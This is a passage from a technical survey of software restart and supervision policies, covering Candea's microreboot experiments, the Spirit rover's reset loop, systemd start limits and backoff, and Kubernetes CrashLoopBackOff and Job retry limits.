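Candea pictures the possible restarts as a tree, with single components at the bottom and the whole system at the root. A restart near the bottom takes less time but is less likely to cure the failure. The main test system was an auction website written in Java, and its average restart times show how much the levels differ:

| What restarts | Average time |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
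| A group of five interdependent components | 0.83 seconds |
| The web front end | 1.03 seconds |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The Java process running the application and its server | 19.1 seconds |
| The machine | about five times as long as the Java process |

The recovery manager first restarts the suspected component and any others that must restart with it. It logs the symptom, the suspected components and the action it took. If the same symptom returns within a set time, the manager restarts the next larger part. If restarting the machine doesn't help, it calls a person. When a symptom has needed a wider restart before, the manager starts at the level that worked. The log also shows cycles, in which restarting either of two components makes the other fail.

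Unlike an Erlang supervisor, Candea's manager runs outside the system it restarts, so its log survives, and it moves up a level after a single restart fails to fix the problem. If one component had a deterministic fault, the manager would alert a person after five restarts: the component, the web front end, the application, the Java process and the machine. Three levels of Erlang supervisors with limits of ten could take 1,331 crashes to give up. But Candea's rule still depends on a time window, because the manager may treat a symptom that returns after the set time as a new failure and start again near the bottom.

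### Injecting faults into an auction site

*Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) reports results from the auction site, and Candea's dissertation describes the experiments in detail. Companies would not share their software, so the group adapted an auction program from Rice University. Their version, eBid, had about 26,000 lines of code, and its database held 132,000 items for sale and 1.5 million bids. Simulated users browsed, bid and sold, pausing an average of seven seconds between clicks.

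The group found no published study of the faults that occur in such systems, so they interviewed ten professionals who worked with them. The most common problems were deadlocks (parts of a program waiting for each other forever), leaks that used up memory or other resources, corrupted internal data, and badly handled errors.

Candea lists the worst outcome for each of 26 types of injected fault:

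- For 17 types, restarting components or the web front end brought the service back.
- Two types cleared up by themselves after the first failed call.
- In one case, a separate store for session data detected the damage and discarded the bad record.
- Four types needed a restart of the Java process, and one needed a restart of the machine.
- Corrupted database tables needed manual repair, which no restart could replace.

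The wider restarts helped when the problem was in a layer that a smaller restart didn't reset, such as a memory leak outside the application. This doesn't contradict Wiger, because restarting the next level up in a supervision tree may do little more than reset additional processes that were already healthy.

For six of the types that needed a restart, the service came back but the database could still contain errors. Four of these involved values that looked valid but were wrong, such as the swapped identities of two users. The program could accept such a value and save incorrect records, which somebody then had to repair. For these four, restarting the whole Java process would have been no better than restarting a component. To detect errors of this kind, the group compared the site's responses with those of a second copy that they knew to be healthy, which isn't possible when every copy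 has the same bug.

A second experiment measured the effect on users. The group ran the site with 500 simulated users and injected three faults, ten minutes apart. 11,752 requests failed when the group recovered by restarting the Java process, compared with 233 when it used microreboots. If one step in a user's task failed, the group counted every request in that task as a failure, which raised both totals.

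Speed explains much of the difference, but a microreboot also leaves the rest of the site running. While the component that registered new users restarted, other users could still browse, search and bid. The difference also came partly from the group's choice to keep session data inside the Java process, because a process restart erased that data and caused more failures after the site was back. An external store would have prevented these later failures, but it raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds.

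In a group of eight servers, the others took over the work of a server that was recovering. This reduced the harm, but an average of 2,280 requests still failed with a process restart, compared with 162 with a microreboot.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The recovery manager used a crude method to identify faulty components. For every web address that failed, it added a point to each component involved in handling that address, and it restarted components whose scores passed a hand-tuned threshold. The three faults in the experiment should have needed three recovery actions and seven component restarts, because one fault affected the group of five. The manager took six actions and made ten restarts. The 233 failed requests include failures caused by these mistakes.

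Restarting the wrong component takes about half a second, so the manager could make over 30 such mistakes in less time than one process restart takes. Mistakes at higher levels take longer. If a fault needs a process restart, trying a component, the web front end and the application first adds about nine seconds to the 19 that the process takes. Starting with a component therefore saves time on average if it fixes more than about a third of failures. This assumes all other failures need a process restart, and it ignores the time taken to notice that an attempt has failed.

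Fault injection suits this kind of comparison because researchers know what they broke and can repeat the same failure under the same load. For eBid, the advantage of microreboots is large enough to be convincing. But the group chose which faults to inject, so the experiments don't measure how often a microreboot would cure failures in ordinary use, and curing 17 of 26 fault types does not mean curing 65 percent of real failures. Candea thought the types that microreboots could not cure made up an insignificant fraction of real failures, but the evidence was mainly interviews and advice from people in industry.

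Many of the injected faults also did their damage only once, so a restart could remove it for good, whereas a bug in the code might cause the same damage again after every restart. Gray's conjecture that most faults in mature software are transient is therefore an assumption of the experiments.

### The Spirit rover's reset loop

Candea cited the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft as an example of successful restarting. Soon after it landed, one of its processes failed to finish on time because of a deadlock that was hard to reproduce. The control software restarted everything, and the spacecraft returned to normal. In January 2004, NASA's Spirit rover developed a fault that restarting could not cure. The fullest account is *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves, who led the team that wrote the rover's software, and Neilson, who led the work on its fault protection.

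Spirit stored its data files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. At every start, the software rebuilt a map of these files in working memory. The commercial file library that built the map kept space in it for deleted files, so the map could grow even while engineers were deleting data. One wrong setting let the library take all the free working memory. Another made the system suspend a task whose request for memory failed, instead of returning an error. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) attributes the failure to incorrect settings, while Reeves and Neilson regard the library's design as the root cause.

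Memory ran out on 21 January, the rover's 18th Martian day, or sol. A health monitor found the suspended task and reset the computer. As the number of files grew, startup alone came to use all the available memory. After the reset, the software rebuilt the map from the same files, tried to create a new file, ran out of memory and reset again. Storing data outside eBid's components made them safe to restart, but on Spirit the stored data preserved the cause of the failure. Candea acknowledges that the more data a program keeps elsewhere, the less a restart can clean up.

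Reeves and Neilson count three resets on sol 18 and believe that a continuous loop probably began early on sol 19, but they give no total. The software delayed the first reset by 15 minutes, the second by 15 minutes and the third by an hour, then repeated the pattern, which would produce 48 resets a day if uninterrupted. The software also loaded alternate copies of itself, which might have fixed a damaged program but could not repair the file system. It had no restart limit, and the only level above it was the team on Earth.

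The delays were meant to give that team time to intervene, and the longest one did. Resets cut off many of the rover's transmissions, but on sol 20 one session fell within the hour-long delay. From its data, the team learned that the computer had been resetting repeatedly.

### Why Spirit could not go to sleep

Spirit normally switched off its computer and most of its electronics every afternoon to save power. It first had to stop activity in the flash file system, which required a semaphore, a lock that only one task can hold at a time. The suspended task still held the lock, and the shutdown procedure had no time limit, so it waited indefinitely and the computer stayed on.

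On sol 20 the engineers sent the rover a direct order to shut down. Its transmission stopped as expected, but 50 minutes later the rover answered another command, which meant it was still awake. The order had started the same procedure, which got stuck at the same lock.

The batteries drained overnight. When the software detected low power, it tried to shut down and failed again. Early on sol 21, the battery charger board, a separate piece of hardware, disconnected the batteries from the electronics, which turned off the computer but left the mission clock running. Spirit started up again when enough sunlight reached its solar panels.

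That morning the team repeatedly sent a command for what they called "crippled mode", which tells the software not to use the flash file system. Hardware processes this command without the software, by setting bits that the software reads when it starts. The team then ordered a reset, and the software created a small, empty file system in working memory and started successfully. The team sent a new shutdown command and confirmed that it had worked when the rover did not answer their next command.

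Switching off the power cleared the bits, so the team had to put the rover back into crippled mode manually each sol. On sol 27 they deleted many old files and their directories, and the rover could then start normally. The resets and failed file operations had corrupted some stored data, so on sol 32 the team erased the flash memory and rebuilt the file system. Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode the mission "may well have been lost."

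The broken file system made four of Spirit's protections ineffective: the reset, the daily shutdown, the shutdown ordered from Earth and the shutdown for low power. A reset led back to the same fault, and every shutdown waited for the file system's lock. The fault therefore blocked both repair and a safe shutdown. The battery board and crippled mode worked because neither needed the file system.

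Candea's rules address both weaknesses by placing an off switch outside the component and a time limit on every lock. But bringing a file system to rest protects its data, so cutting the power without doing this first is safe only if the storage can survive a crash.

In April 2004, the engineers changed the software so that the rover entered crippled mode by itself after multiple resets, falling back on a simpler configuration much as Armstrong had recommended. They also limited how long shutdown waited for the flash file system. If shutdown still did not finish, a hardware alarm clock forced the power off and on again. The team decided against capping the library's memory, although they thought a cap was the correct design, because testing what happened when the library reached it would have delayed the other fixes.

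NASA's Curiosity rover had a similar problem in 2013. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, errors in flash memory prevented its main computer from switching off for a normal recharge. Ground controllers moved the rover to its backup computer, which left it without a dependable spare.

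## Unix service managers and systemd start limits, 2000 to 2026

A Unix server runs dozens of background services, often with nobody watching, and the program that starts them needs a rule for a service that keeps failing. Early init paused for five minutes and tried again. The service managers that followed it chose different rules:

| Service manager | What it does when a service keeps failing |
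|---|---|
| daemontools | Waits a second between starts and tries forever |
| launchd (Apple's macOS) | Spaces starts at least ten seconds apart by default and keeps trying |
| Upstart (Ubuntu Linux) | Stops for good after a set number of restarts in a set time |
| SMF (Solaris) | Stops restarting the service and marks it for maintenance until an administrator clears it |

Daemontools follows the simplest rule by pausing for one second after it starts a service, according to Bernstein's *The supervise program*. A service that has run for an hour therefore restarts immediately, while one that exits at once can restart up to 86,400 times a day. Two later, similar programs use nearly the same delay. Runit waits a second if a service exits immediately, according to a manual page reproduced with Debian's *svscan(8)*, and *s6 supervise* gives a minimum of one second between two starts. These delays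 limit the processor time that a crash loop uses, but they do not stop the loop.

Systemd, which first appeared in 2010, is now the init program and service manager on most major Linux distributions. It has a restart delay and a start limit, which administrators can set separately for each service. A longer delay can prevent the limit from taking effect, which often surprises people.

### When systemd restarts a service

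Systemd reads a configuration file for each thing it manages, which it calls a unit. Many units are services, but others are network sockets, disk mounts or timers. A service's Restart= setting determines which kinds of exit lead to a restart. The default is "no". With "on-failure", which the current manual recommends for long-running services, systemd restarts a service that exits with an error code, is killed by a signal or exceeds a time limit. With "always", it also restarts a service that exits normally. These three values correspond roughly to Erlang's temporary, transient and permanent children.

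With another value, "on-abnormal", systemd restarts a service after a crash or a timeout but not after an error code, so a program can exit on its own without being restarted. Systemd can also detect a service that has stopped working without exiting. If an administrator sets WatchdogSec=, the service must send a message at regular intervals, and systemd kills it when the messages stop. Whichever restart value is set, systemd doesn't restart a service that somebody stopped with "systemctl stop".

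A program can sometimes detect a deterministic fault, such as a mistake in its own configuration file, and exit with a particular code. If the administrator lists that code under RestartPreventExitStatus=, systemd leaves the service down after the first such failure. This avoids a crash loop, provided that the program's developers have identified the fault correctly.

In all other cases systemd waits for the time in RestartSec=, 100 milliseconds by default, and starts the service again.

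### What counts towards the start limit

StartLimitBurst= sets the number of starts that systemd allows within a window, and StartLimitIntervalSec= sets the window's length. The defaults are five starts in ten seconds. Systemd refuses a sixth start within the window and leaves the service in the failed state. It then logs "Start request repeated too quickly", as a demonstration in *Reliability and resources* shows. Systemd allows new starts once the window has ended but doesn't attempt one itself.

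The limit applies to every start, including those an administrator orders by hand. Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's main developers, explained to a user in *Behavior of RestartSec= & Restart= parameters* that this is why the settings refer to a start limit and not a restart limit. An administrator who restarts a service after each edit to its configuration file can therefore use up the allowance even if the service has never crashed.

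Some users objected to this. Schmidt (2013) reported that when the limit blocked a manual restart, systemd printed only a general message about a failed job. An earlier request to exempt manual commands had already been turned down because the behaviour was not considered a bug. In a discussion on Red Hat's bug tracker, a developer wrote, "To avoid busy loops we rate limit everything." The developer argued that systemd can't distinguish between people, scripts and other programs because they all use the same interface, and that a script can cause a tight loop as easily as a crash can.

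With the default settings this is a minor problem for an administrator, because the window ends after ten seconds. It is a bigger problem with a long window, such as the limit of three starts in five minutes that a user asked about in 2019. The command "systemctl reset-failed" clears the count immediately, much like the signal that cleared init's counts. According to the manual for systemd version 215, an older release, a successful manual start also turns automatic restarting back on.

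Systemd can also lose the count by accident, which makes the limit ineffective. Replying to the 2019 question in *Fwd*, Poettering (2019) pointed out that systemd removes a unit from memory, along with its count, if no other unit refers to it.

The start limit originally applied only to services. Poettering (*systemd.service*) moved its settings into the section of the configuration file that all unit types share, and made systemd check the limit earlier when starting a unit. The order matters when systemd listens on a socket for a service and starts the service when data arrives. If the service dies before reading the data, the data is still waiting, so systemd keeps starting the service again, even if Restart= is set to "no", until the start limit ends the loop.

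A unit can also have start conditions, such as the existence of a certain file, and systemd skips the start if a condition is false. Before the change, systemd checked the conditions first and checked the start limit only if they held. Skipped starts didn't count toward the limit, so something could keep requesting them indefinitely. After the change, systemd checked the limit first, and skipped starts counted too.

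### How a longer delay disables the limit

In *systemd*, Stapelberg (2024) works through the default settings for a service that crashes 100 milliseconds after each start, for example because its network address isn't available yet. The service starts at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. It crashes for the fifth time at 0.9 seconds, and systemd stops restarting it at one second.

A slower crash gives a different result. If a service always fails after the same time, its sixth start comes after five failures and five delays. Systemd gives up only if that start falls inside the window, so the limit takes effect only when:

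StartLimitBurst × (RestartSec + time until failure) ≤ StartLimitIntervalSec

With the defaults, this means that the delay and the time until failure must add up to no more than two seconds. A service that takes more than about 1.9 seconds to fail never reaches the limit:

| RestartSec | Time until failure | When the sixth start is due | Result with the default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | systemd gives up |
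| 0.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8 seconds | systemd gives up |
| 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds | 15.5 seconds | about 27,900 restarts a day, without end |
| 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 25.5 seconds | about 16,900 restarts a day, without end |

The last row shows the effect of setting RestartSec=5 and changing nothing else. The administrator may only want to slow the restarts, but six starts no longer fit into ten seconds, so systemd never stops restarting the service. Any delay of two seconds or more has this effect. Keeping a limit of five starts with a five-second delay requires a window of at least 30 seconds to catch a service that fails after one second, and at least 75 seconds to catch one that fails after ten.

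Ramos (2022) had a problem with a graphics driver on Gentoo Linux and found that systemd kept restarting the graphical login screen, which also made it impossible to log in on the text consoles. Ramos saw that the default limit was five and concluded that the limit wasn't working. The report doesn't establish the cause, but a login screen that took more than two seconds to fail would have stayed below the limit, which may explain the restarts. The result resembled the lockouts of 1991, but the endless restarts caused it rather than the pause.

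Some administrators use the same arithmetic deliberately. *Add RestartSec directive and increase StartLimitBurst* (Allot, 2020) sets a delay of ten seconds and makes the window equal to the number of starts multiplied by the delay. Because every failed run also takes some time, the window always ends just before the start that would exceed the limit, so automatic restarts can never trigger it.

Systemd counts starts in a fixed window, whereas Erlang's window slides forward with each new crash. Systemd stores only the time when the window opened and the number of starts since then. The first start after the window expires opens a new one and restarts the count.

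Systemd's method and a sliding window set the same threshold for a service that fails at regular intervals. If the failures are irregular, systemd can allow almost twice as many starts in a short time. Suppose a service runs for 9.55 seconds, then dies immediately after every restart. Its first five starts fall in the first window. The sixth, at about 10.05 seconds, opens a new window that allows five starts in total. Systemd therefore allows nine restarts in less than a second before it gives up, while a sliding window with the same limits would allow five.

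### Growing delays

Version 254, in July 2023, introduced what the systemd announcement calls exponentially growing restart intervals. RestartSec= sets the first delay, RestartMaxDelaySec= sets the longest, and RestartSteps= sets how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. Each delay is longer than the one before by a constant ratio:

ratio = (RestartMaxDelaySec / RestartSec)^(1 / RestartSteps)

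In the manual's example, the delay rises from 10 seconds to a maximum of 160 seconds in four steps. Each step multiplies the delay by 16^(1/4), or 2, so the delays are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and remain at 160 after that. Both new settings are off by default, and neither has any effect without the other.

A growing delay can keep a failing service from reaching the start limit, just as a fixed one can. In the manual's example the first five delays add up to 310 seconds, and the default window of ten seconds expires before the second start. A very short first delay may not be enough to prevent this. If the delay grows from 100 milliseconds to one minute in five steps, by a factor of about 3.6 each time, the first five delays still add up to 23 seconds. An administrator who wants both a growing delay and an eventual stop has to set a window long enough to cover the delays and the service's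 running time. With the manual's delays and a limit of five starts in ten minutes, systemd would give up on a service if every run failed within about 58 seconds.

Administrators often don't want systemd to give up on a service. One program that encrypts DNS queries used to restart after a fixed delay of three seconds. Brilliant reported in *When systemd service fail to start, use an exponential backoff delay* that systemd might stop trying to start it, at least on Fedora Linux, if the network came up too slowly. The new configuration in Brilliant's *Merge pull request #171 from m13253/m13253/restart-backoff* lets the delay grow from one second to 76 seconds in nine steps and turns off the start limit. By the formula above, a three-second delay should already have kept the service under the default limit, so either that machine had a stricter limit or something besides automatic restarts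 was adding to the count.

A month after the 2023 release, a user on a Fedora mailing list asked for a different remedy, a cooldown like init's, after which systemd would return a misbehaving service to normal operation. In an answer quoted by Satenstein, Poettering said the idea made sense and was already on the project's to-do list. A cooldown would keep the quick first attempts and clear warning that a limit gives, but nobody would have to restart the service by hand after every long outage. RabbitMQ's modified Erlang supervisor worked this way.

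The growing delay also doesn't reset when a service recovers. *DD 102* (Dold, 2026), a draft restart policy for the payment system GNU Taler, describes this problem in systemd 257, the version in the current Debian release. systemd calculates the delay from the number of automatic restarts, and time spent running properly doesn't reduce that number. Suppose a service fails often enough to reach a five-minute delay, then recovers and runs for a week. If it then crashes once for an unrelated reason, systemd still waits five minutes before restarting it. Only a manual stop and start, or a command such as `reset-failed`, clears the number.

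Some administrators have systemd restart a service at regular intervals, for instance to release leaked memory. These planned restarts also count toward the restart delay, so a service that has never failed eventually waits the maximum delay at every restart. The start limit applies only to starts within ten seconds, but the delay may depend on restarts from months earlier.

Version 258 lets a service reset the delay by sending systemd a message once it determines that it is healthy. The service has the most information about its own condition, but Dold notes that every program would need new code to send the message and that version 257 ignores it. The Taler draft therefore uses a fixed ten-second delay, which never needs resetting.

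The project tagged systemd 262, the most recent full release, on 22 September 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*). It adds RestartRandomizedDelaySec=, a setting that randomly varies the restart delay. Linux Adictos' *systemd 262 llega con importantes mejoras para contenedores* suggests using it where several services might try to recover at the same moment. For example, if a shared database fails, every service that needs it may crash at once, and with identical delays they would all reconnect at once.

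### Escalating to other units and to the whole machine

Systemd offers two main ways to escalate a failure. OnFailure= names other units to start when a service enters the failed state, such as one that sends a message to an administrator. StartLimitAction= sets what happens when a service reaches the start limit. By default, systemd only refuses the start, but it can also reboot the machine. The version 215 manual lists three kinds of reboot: one that shuts everything down normally, one that kills all processes but should leave the file systems clean, and one that restarts the machine immediately and may lose data.

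The two settings are easy to confuse. In *Confusing systemd behaviour with OnFailure= and Restart=* (2018), a user wanted systemd to restart an application a few times and reboot the machine only if that didn't help. According to the manual at the time, a service with automatic restarts entered the failed state only after reaching the start limit, so the user put the reboot under OnFailure=. But when the user killed the application once as a test, the machine rebooted immediately.

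According to the current manual, however, a service in normal mode passes through the failed or inactive state before each restart, which would explain why the reboot came so early. Version 254 added an optional "direct" mode, which skips that state and doesn't trigger OnFailure= during automatic restarts. StartLimitAction= suited the user's purpose better because it takes effect only when the start limit is reached.

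StartLimitAction= works only if the service can restart often enough to reach the start limit. With RestartSec=5, StartLimitAction=reboot and the default window, the reboot will never happen. An administrator who wants a reboot at the first failure can set the limit to one start and make the window very long. Olbrich (2013), in *ratelimit*, corrected a counting error in systemd partly to support this use on systems where a watchdog detects the failure.

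Rebooting skips every level of restart between the service and the whole machine. In Candea's experiments, only 1 of 26 fault types needed a restart of the machine, and the reboot interrupted everything else that was running. Rebooting makes most sense on a device with one main job and no operator nearby, where a service that stays down leaves the device useless anyway.

With this setting, a deterministic fault causes a reboot loop. Systemd keeps its counts in memory, so they reset at each boot, and a service that fails immediately reaches the limit again within a second of its first start. The systemd *NEWS* file (2026) describes a safeguard added in version 261. If the machine shuts down less than 15 seconds after starting, systemd delays the last part of the shutdown "in order to avoid tight boot loops". This limits the loop to four boots a minute but doesn't end it. An administrator may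 still have only a few seconds to log in and correct the fault.

### Whether a service should stay down

The default settings give a service that crashes quickly about a second to recover, but many ordinary outages last longer. In the forum thread *Expose systemd's RestartSec?*, a robot developer described a USB camera that sometimes disconnected when the power supply fluctuated. The camera came back after a few seconds, but by then its service had reached the limit and was "down for good". The developer worked around this by wrapping the service in a script that slept for a few seconds, which in effect added a restart delay.

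Arvados, a platform for storing and analysing scientific data, tried to avoid this outcome by packaging configuration files that set the window to zero, which disables the start limit. Systemd's developers renamed the window setting from StartLimitInterval= to StartLimitIntervalSec= in version 230. According to the bug report Arvados' *systemd unit files should be compatible with older systemd versions*, the files worked on newer versions but failed on older ones. Administrators with an older version had to repair the files each time a package installation or upgrade replaced them.

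The report proposed keeping the default ten-second window and raising the allowed number of starts to 12, because the setting for the number of starts had kept its name. The services already waited one second before each restart, so a 13th start would come at least 12 seconds after the first, outside the window. The limit would remain enabled, but automatic restarts would never trigger it.

Arvados also considered having each service wait and retry when something it depended on was missing, much as Hebert recommended for Erlang workers. The report objected that systemd would then count the service as alive the whole time, so administrators could no longer use systemd's ordinary tools to log restarts or raise alarms about them.

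Stapelberg argues that servers should generally restart failed services without limit. If every service keeps trying, all of them eventually come up after a temporary failure, in whatever order their dependencies recover, as long as no two services each need the other to start first. The administrator could instead declare the dependencies in systemd, but then stopping one service by hand also stops those that depend on it, and the administrator has to remember to start them again. Stapelberg guesses that the default limit exists to stop a crashing service from draining a laptop's battery, and argues that a delay of about five seconds between restarts would achieve the same thing.

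The argument for leaving a failed service down is that repeated restarts can do harm when the fault is permanent. In a 2012 Fedora discussion, *service restart question*, a packager of the MySQL database objected to enabling automatic restarts by default. MySQL's own supervisor script had restarted it after crashes for years, but moving that job to systemd had gone badly, partly because systemd couldn't distinguish between different kinds of crash. The packager wanted developers to test and adjust the timing for each service first. A service that stays down is also easier to notice because it remains in the failed state until somebody acts, whereas a service in a slow crash loop may appear to be running whenever a monitoring program checks it.

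The Taler draft tries to treat the two kinds of fault differently. Its services retry forever, ten seconds apart, unless they exit with code 6, for a faulty configuration, or code 9, for another failure known to be permanent, in which case they stay down. A service must not use either code when a database is temporarily unreachable, even if it discovers the problem while starting. Dold acknowledges that recovery from a single crash takes longer than it would with a shorter delay, that a long outage causes more attempts than a growing delay would, and that a program that returns code 6 or 9 by mistake during a brief outage stays down until an operator intervenes.

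This policy seems better for servers than systemd's defaults because it quickly stops restarting a program that has recognised a permanent fault, and otherwise doesn't give up on a service after one second. Its weakness is that a service with a permanent fault no programmer foresaw can restart up to 8,640 times a day, so somebody needs another way to find out. The draft suggests an alarm after three automatic restarts in 15 minutes, as counted by systemd.

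That count leaves out starts triggered by incoming network traffic, so it misses some loops. A socket-activated service can crash and start again many times while the count stays at zero. Traffic can also restart a service that has just exited with code 6 or 9, so the draft makes systemd close the socket whenever the service stops for good. Switching off the limit doesn't help a service that never starts. If systemd treats the database as a strict requirement and the database fails to start, systemd doesn't run the dependent service, and no restart rule applies to it. Starting the database later doesn't start the dependent service, so an operator has to start that service by hand.

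## Kubernetes CrashLoopBackOff: restarts that slow down but do not end

Systemd starts a service in response to an event, such as a boot, a crash or a command. If the start fails and no other event follows, the service stays down, like the one whose database came up late. Kubernetes, which runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster, instead stores a description of what should be running (the desired state). Its control programs keep comparing that with what they observe and act on any difference, so a missed event usually does no lasting harm.

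Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package each program with the files it needs and isolate it from other programs on the same machine. One or more containers placed together on a machine form a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Each machine, or node, has a process supervisor called the kubelet, which starts the containers in that node's pods and restarts them when they fail.

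Other programs, called controllers, manage the whole cluster. One kind of controller maintains a ReplicaSet, a set number of identical pods. If the desired number is three and the controller finds two, it creates another. A Deployment manages ReplicaSets and replaces old versions of a program with new ones, while a DaemonSet runs a pod on every suitable node. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) explains that these programs keep all their lasting data in a separate store called etcd. Any of them can crash, restart and read what it needs from the store, much as Candea's crash-only components did.

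A crash loop doesn't normally escalate from the kubelet to the controllers above it. A pod whose container keeps crashing still exists and counts toward the controller's total, so the controller doesn't replace it. The kubelet keeps restarting the container on the same node.

### The default delays

A pod's restart policy can be Always, OnFailure or Never, which correspond roughly to Erlang's permanent, transient and temporary children. Under Always and OnFailure, the kubelet delays restarts, doubling the wait from 10 seconds up to a cap of 300. Under Always, the delay applies even to a container that finished its work normally. *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten these delays, notes that the behaviour had barely changed for most of Kubernetes' life.

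For a container that fails 10 seconds after every start, the rule gives this timeline:

| Restart | Delay before it | Time since the first start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 4 | 80 seconds | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| 5 | 160 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 300 seconds | 11 minutes 10 seconds |
| 7 | 300 seconds | 16 minutes 20 seconds |

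From then on, each cycle takes 310 seconds, 10 running and 300 waiting. The container restarts about 279 times a day and runs about 3 percent of the time. Further failures don't change this rate, and the developers note in the proposal that the restarts continue indefinitely.

A sample listing in Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* shows a pod in the CrashLoopBackOff state after 200 restarts in two days and nine hours. With backoff delays, a container that failed 10 seconds after each start would have restarted about 660 times in that period, so this one must have run longer before some of its crashes.

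The rule copes with temporary outages much better than Erlang's or systemd's defaults. If a container dies immediately because its database is down, the kubelet tries again 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 seconds after the first crash. A one-minute outage therefore keeps the container down for about 70 seconds, and nobody has to restart it by hand. After a long outage, the container may stay down for up to five minutes after the database returns.

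The kubelet goes back to the start of the delays once a container has run for 10 minutes without a problem. This threshold was originally twice the maximum delay, and the developers call it arbitrary. It has a large effect on programs that crash slowly:

- A container that always crashes after 9 minutes 50 seconds never earns a reset. It eventually waits five minutes after each crash, so it is down for about a third of the time.
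- A container that always crashes after 10 minutes 10 seconds earns a reset every time. It waits at most 10 seconds and is down for less than 2 percent of the time.

The second container crashes about 139 times a day and the first about 97 times, yet the second gets shorter restart delays. Operators may also overlook its crashes, since it spends almost no time in the CrashLoopBackOff state.

### Where the behaviour differs from the rule

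While preparing the proposal, the developers reported two ways in which the kubelet departs from this description. The first is a bug that lets a container restart once without delay. The kubelet doesn't create its record of a container's delays until after the first restart, so the 10-second delay comes before the second restart. In the developers' log of a test pod, the container finished its first run at 116 seconds and was running again at 118. CrashLoopBackOff appeared only after the second run.

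With the bug, the container in the table restarts after 10, 30, 60, 110, 200 and 370 seconds. It restarts ten times in the first half hour instead of nine, and the steady rate stays the same. The immediate restart is probably useful, since many transient faults clear on the first attempt. Kubernetes' *Container Restarts*, a draft of the official documentation, presents this restart as the normal first step.

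The other gap is that the kubelet stores its record of delays only in memory. If the kubelet restarts, for example to apply a new setting, every crashing container on the node starts again from the shortest delay. An Erlang supervisor also loses its restart history when its parent restarts it, as does systemd after a reboot. Some administrators reset the delays deliberately, with tools that delete crashing pods so that a controller replaces them.

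Losing the record does little damage if the rule exists only to limit load, because the delays soon grow again. Limiting load was apparently the rule's only purpose. Early contributors told the proposal's developers that the behaviour "was not designed beyond the motivation to throttle misbehaving containers." Each restart can require the kubelet to remove the old container, attach storage, download the program again and fetch passwords. Each restart also sends about five status updates to the API server, the program through which all other parts of Kubernetes read and write stored data. A cluster can easily handle the roughly 1,400 updates a day caused by one broken container restarting 279 times.

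Doubling the delay between restarts allows a few early attempts and then protects the node. But the kubelet never stops restarting the container, even when repeated failures strongly suggest a deterministic fault.

### Jobs that give up and Deployments that only report

Kubernetes does have a restart limit for Jobs, which run one or more pods until they complete a task. A Job's backoffLimit sets how many times it may retry. The Job controller, rather than the kubelet, usually handles these retries, and it creates a new pod rather than restarting the failed one.

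*Chapter 37. Jobs*, from an older version of the documentation for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, gives a default limit of six retries, with delays that double from 10 seconds up to a cap of six minutes. If every pod fails after 10 seconds, the seven runs take 70 seconds and the six delays add up to 630, so the Job gives up after less than 12 minutes. An example Job that calculates pi in Kubernetes' own documentation allows only four retries, so with the same delays and run times it would give up after 200 seconds.

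An administrator can also limit the Job's total running time by setting activeDeadlineSeconds. When the time runs out, Kubernetes stops all the Job's pods and marks the Job as failed, even if it has retries left, according to *Kubernetes Jobs and CronJobs*. This catches a task that hangs without failing, which a failure count would miss.

A third setting, podFailurePolicy, lets the Job controller respond differently to different kinds of failure. Kubernetes' *KEP-5593* (2025) reproduces an example with three retries and two rules. If the main container exits with code 1, 2 or 3, the whole Job fails at once. If Kubernetes disrupted the pod, for instance to empty a node for maintenance, the failure doesn't count towards the retry limit. This improves on systemd's list of exit codes because it also prevents failures the program didn't cause from using up its retries.

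Large Jobs often divide their work into numbered tasks, called indexes. Under backoffLimit, all the tasks share one allowance of failures, as an Erlang supervisor's children do, so one broken task can end the whole Job. Kubernetes' *KEP-3850* proposed counting failures separately for each index, as AWS Batch already did.

Kubernetes (2025) gives an example with ten tasks running in parallel, each allowed one retry. A task that exits with code 42 fails immediately, without the retry. The other tasks continue, but if more than five tasks fail, Kubernetes ends the whole Job. The retry limit stops a single bad task, while the limit on failed tasks stops the Job when a problem probably affects them all.

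Once a Job has failed, Kubernetes doesn't retry it. But a CronJob creates a new Job at each scheduled time, with a full allowance of retries. A nightly Job with a deterministic fault therefore fails every night until somebody notices and fixes it.

A Deployment has no such limit. Its progress deadline, 10 minutes by default, applies while it rolls out a new version of a program. If the new pods make no progress in that time, the Deployment controller marks the rollout as having exceeded its deadline. Kubernetes takes no further action on the rollout, and the kubelet keeps restarting the failing containers. For the container in the table, this happens after five or six restarts if the container never becomes ready. A person or another program has to read the status and decide whether to return to the old version. The deadline no longer applies once the rollout has finished, so a service that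 starts crashing a week later doesn't trigger it.

The difference makes sense for many services. If a Job fails, somebody will probably look for the missing result. If Kubernetes stopped restarting a web server, the server would stay down after a temporary outage, which is what systemd's users complained about. But restarting a permanently broken service 279 times a day doesn't fix it, and can put load on other systems.

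### Proposals for a maximum number of restarts

One Red Hat customer asked for a limit of 10 or 20 restarts per pod for this reason (Dharma, *Set pod restart count limit under restart policy in pods RHOCP 4*). The customer's pods fetched passwords and certificates at startup from a central service outside the cluster. If someone had defined one of these secrets wrongly, the container failed and fetched everything again a few minutes later. Each failing pod made thousands of requests a day, and together these pods sometimes doubled the service's normal load of millions of requests.

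A broken pod that restarts 279 times a day and makes thousands of requests must make several at each start, and it would take hundreds of such pods to double a load of millions. These figures are a customer's rough estimates, but they show a weakness in the kubelet's delays. The kubelet slows each container separately, without information about the total load on a service outside the cluster.

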